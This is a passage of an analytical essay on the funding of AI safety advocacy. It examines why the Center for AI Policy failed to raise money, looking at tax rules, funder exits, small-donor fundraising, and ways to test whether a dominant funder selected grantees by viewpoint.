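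Funders also held advocacy to a higher standard than research. A weak research grant usually does no worse than waste money, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that Congress is slow to repeal. Some funders also worried that a weak group would use up the time congressional staff had for stronger ones. Tristan Williams found the fear of backlash reasonable but the worry about staff time less so, because a congressman who attended the Center's demonstrations of AI risks later went to other groups' events. By that account, funders wanted leaders of exceptional ability and staff with long experience in Washington or in AI safety. Newcomers struggle to meet that standard because people get such experience by working for advocacy groups, which cannot hire them without money.

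How a donor measures success also matters. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it asked how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing. In a hypothetical case, an ambitious bill would do 100 units of good and has a 2% chance of passing, while a modest bill would do 5 units and has a 30% chance. The ambitious bill has the higher expected value, 2 units against 1.5, but it is much more likely to fail. A donor who looks mainly at results will tend to prefer the modest bill.

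Tristan Williams also described a general preference for research. AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and perhaps five. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, but none trained people specifically for advocacy. Direct lobbying received an estimated 2.5% of AI safety spending as a best guess, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. These estimates rest on incomplete public records, and some funders do not report political grants. A low share does not prove bias, since a funder might sincerely conclude that research does more good, but it does show how few donors a lobbying group could turn to.

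#### Tax rules and lobbying

American tax law narrows the pool of donors further. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), but such a charity may spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a type of organization that can lobby without limit but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. For a donor with a marginal tax rate of 35%, a $10,000 gift to a charity would cost $6,500 after tax, while the same gift to the Center cost the full $10,000.

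Many institutional donors are also reluctant or unable to fund lobbying. Tristan Williams estimated that the rules effectively closed off about 38% of American giving: foundations (19%), donor-advised funds (18%), which are accounts that donors pay into and give from over time, and corporate matching programs (0.5%). The estimate is probably too high, because for some of these sources such gifts may only be more complicated. Large organizations avoid much of the problem by running a charity alongside a separate lobbying arm. The Center was trying to start its own charity, but delays at the tax authority were holding up a donor's pledge to it.

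The rules cannot explain why the dominant funder refused, because it had recommended large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group, for both its charitable and its lobbying work. Both that group and the Center lobbied Congress on AI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation put more weight on moderate bills, such as funding for the government's standards agency, and had hired more people from traditional policy work. Either difference could explain the refusal. Outsiders could tell which one mattered if the funder had backed a group with equally experienced staff that promoted the Center's bill, or a less experienced group that promoted more moderate bills.

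#### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The tax rules and the preference for research were the same in 2024, when donors were writing six-figure checks, so neither can explain the drop by itself. They help explain why the Center had so few possible donors that losing several was fatal. Possible later causes of the drop include the founders' departures and SFF's new limit on lobbying groups. Some funders also told Green-Lowe that politics no longer looked like an effective way to make AI safer. A reader who worked in government relations added that press coverage had begun to tie advocacy groups to their rich backers, which made funding federal policy work less attractive.

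If the Center closed because it was badly run, its failure was an ordinary one, but if the dominant funder's refusal spread to other funders through private conversations, it was a case of selection. Green-Lowe said that none of the eight gave him a specific criticism, so he could neither correct a fault nor refute an accusation. The case is some evidence of strong pressure, because a group with no patron did fail, but young nonprofits with troubled teams often fail under any funder. With the invented survival rates used earlier, one such failure would favor strong pressure by only 2.25 to one, and the Center's internal problems lower that ratio.

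### Organizations that lost the dominant funder

Judging by the Center alone would repeat the mistake of judging by MIRI, since people know about each because of how its story turned out. It would be fairer to take every organization that lost the dominant funder's support in a given period and count how many closed.

Good Ventures created something close to such a sample in 2024, when it left several causes at once. Those causes accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. The announcement did not list them, but a forum reader familiar with the animal welfare groups named wild animal welfare, work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. The reader thought gene editing might be another. Staff of the dominant funder said its budget for farmed animals would not shrink, and money from the dropped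 work would go to other farmed animal work.

The grantees had mostly done nothing to provoke these exits. Moskovitz wrote that he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and that he would rather someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". What happened to the grantees afterward is therefore useful evidence about their other funding options, because it is less likely to reflect the funder punishing a group or judging that it had failed.

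Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. A few months after the 2024 exit, a Rethink Priorities staff member described on the Effective Altruism Forum what had happened to each line of work. Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support for everything except LessWrong in a separate decision the year before, so it counts as a group that lost the funder but not as one of the 2024 exits.

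| Work that lost support | What happened to the money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insect welfare at Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund, another foundation, committed to pay through 2026 | Replaced for a fixed period |
| Other invertebrate and wild animal work at Rethink Priorities | No secure source a few months later | At risk |
| Digital minds at Rethink Priorities | Some money from elsewhere, with no long-term commitment | Partly replaced |
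| Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong | Tallinn and other donors covered some of the work | Shrank, then recovered |

One of the four projects found replacement funding, two lost part of their funding, and one had no secure money when the staff member wrote. Neither organization closed. Rethink Priorities is still listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 as the charity that receives the grant for an AI policy project. Someone who checked only whether the organizations survived would conclude that losing the dominant funder did no harm, even though some of the projects were short of money.

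The count is too small and too selective to settle anything. Rethink Priorities works on many subjects and has several donors, so it can lose one program without closing. A group that studied only wild animals would be in much greater danger of closing. A group that had already closed would also be less likely to have someone posting about it, so a count based on a forum has survivorship bias. The dominant funder's grants database is a better starting point. A researcher could use it to list every organization that received money for the dropped causes between 2022 and 2024, then check their later tax filings for income, staff and closure.

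Most of the affected work was also outside AI. Other animal welfare foundations care about insects, but in 2025 no comparable funder stepped in for a group lobbying Congress to regulate AI. The affected work closest to AI safety was on digital minds. In October 2025 the funder's chief executive announced that Good Ventures was open to that work again, and would consider more right-of-center AI policy groups and some research on the long-term future case by case. A group with over a year of reserves could have waited for this change, but the Center for AI Policy had one month of reserves and could not.

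### Whether small donors can replace a patron

Small donors offer a third route, with some advantages for a lobbying group. They are less likely than foundations to need a tax deduction, and journalists can hardly describe a group funded by a few hundred modest gifts as one billionaire's project.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser shows how much this route can raise for a famous organization. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, less than a third of the $6 million target and an average of about $5,150 each. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money, averaging about $7,200 each, while new donors averaged about $3,500.

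Donors gave MIRI $514,853 before 25 December and $582,427 on 31 December alone. If they had stopped before Christmas, MIRI would have collected less than a third of SFF's $1.6 million match. The result therefore depended on a patron's offer as well as on the donors, and a group without such an offer would have had less to advertise in the final week.

At MIRI's average gift, the Center for AI Policy would have needed about 310 donors a year to cover its budget, fewer than MIRI found in a month. But MIRI had been raising money for 25 years, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestseller three months earlier. The Center was two years old, and most of its audience worked in Congress. Tristan Williams thought it should have done more to explain itself to the LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum communities, though the odds of raising enough there were probably low.

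Small donors also have trouble judging lobbying. Much of the work happens in private meetings, and the Center could not name the offices that had accepted its edits without breaking Washington's conventions. One forum reader found Green-Lowe's case hard to assess from outside, and relied instead on the fact that professional funders could see the same case and had declined. That is a reasonable way for a busy person to decide, but it means the funders' refusals also cost the Center money from individuals. Tristan Williams proposed an informal group that would share recommendations about advocacy, to give individuals other advice to follow.

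Pause campaigns have managed on far less, because volunteers do much of the work. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) reported grants from Tallinn of $20,000 to PauseAI and $30,000 and $88,900 to two other moratorium campaigns, all through Lightspeed Grants. PauseAI is no longer an example, since its global organization was due to receive about $1.5 million through SFF in 2026.

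### The reply that good proposals are scarce

The dominant funder's staff instead say that groups like the Center go unfunded because good proposals are scarcer than money. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, gave this reason for the small number of right-of-center grantees. He said his team had been looking for such groups for years and regularly recommended them to other funders. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research, said that when his team tried to find out what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He also conceded that the team had too few grantmakers.

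A shortage of staff has become the more common explanation. The funder's employees titled a 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* sought recruiters to find people to start new organizations, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. This explanation is easier to believe from a funder trying to give about $1 billion to AI work in a year, which has good reason to want more proposals, than from one short of money.

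Inexperienced founders face an additional obstacle. One of the funder's grantmakers wrote that it held grants for starting an organization to a higher standard than other grants to the same person, because seed money for new organizations, especially those with young founders, often led to complications that research grants did not. Four volunteers with no political experience would struggle to meet that standard whatever bill they supported.

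But the funder's staff decide which proposals count as good, and it is hard to separate that judgment from whether they agree with the proposal, as readers of Cremer and Kemp's paper pointed out. A funder that goes looking for founders also influences what proposals exist. If recruiters look for people to run testing organizations and nobody looks for people to run campaigns, there will be more proposals for testing organizations. A shortage of good dissenting proposals would then result partly from the funder's earlier choices.

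Muehlhauser's account gives both explanations. Good Ventures had told the staff that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, so the donor's viewpoint limited funding for groups doing that work. He described that limit as fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed.

The funder's list of grants cannot show whether it is biased against right-leaning groups, because the list leaves out the applications. If there were 200 applicants and no right-leaning grantees, that would be stronger evidence of bias if 40 of the applicants were right-leaning than if two were. Critics have still tried to settle the question from the list. One forum participant gave an AI model a spreadsheet of the funder's 2024 grants, asked it to find right-leaning political groups in the United States, and reported that there seemed to be none. Others pointed to older grants, such as one in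 2021 to a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union.

#### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would compare proposals that differ only in their goal. The funder could take past applications from policy groups that proposed a licensing campaign, replace that campaign with a goal its staff favor, keep the same team, budget and plan, and give the two versions to different reviewers. If the licensing version scored much lower, viewpoint would be affecting the judgment of quality. The reviewers might still be right that licensing is a worse idea, but the funder could no longer attribute the refusals to weak teams.

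A second test, which economists use to look for discrimination in lending and hiring, compares the success rates of dissenting and ordinary groups that barely qualified for a grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the funder requires ordinary groups to have at least a 20% chance of success, but dissenting ones at least 40%. Among the groups that barely qualified, the dissenters would then succeed about twice as often. If the funder used the same bar for both and good dissenting proposals were rare, the two would succeed about equally often, although there would be fewer dissenters. Researchers would need the funder's internal ratings and a measure of success that both sides accept, which is hard to find in policy work.

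Good Ventures' change of position in October 2025 offers a third test, which needs fewer private records. If Good Ventures had been turning away strong right-of-center AI policy groups, grants to them should have risen soon after it became more open to them. If few such groups existed, grants should have risen slowly as new ones formed. The test would have to account for growth in the total budget and should include groups the staff had previously referred to other donors.

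The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round provides some relevant evidence because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. The list shows $785,000 from Moskovitz for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, and $480,000 for PauseAI's global organization, alongside $1,017,000 from Tallinn. Both grantees existed well before 2026, and PauseAI had been asking for a worldwide halt since 2023. Moskovitz, the main donor behind the dominant funder, was therefore willing to support a protest group that had never resembled that funder's usual grantees after different evaluators had examined it.

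This moderately favors selection by the people who judge proposals over a shortage of good ones. The evidence is not stronger because, by then, PauseAI had three more years of work to show, AI had become more capable, and Moskovitz's views may have changed. It is also unclear whether PauseAI had ever asked the dominant funder's staff for money. If the staff had rejected an application, their written reasons would be better evidence than any of the three tests, because those reasons would show whether the staff objected to PauseAI's goal or to the way it was run.
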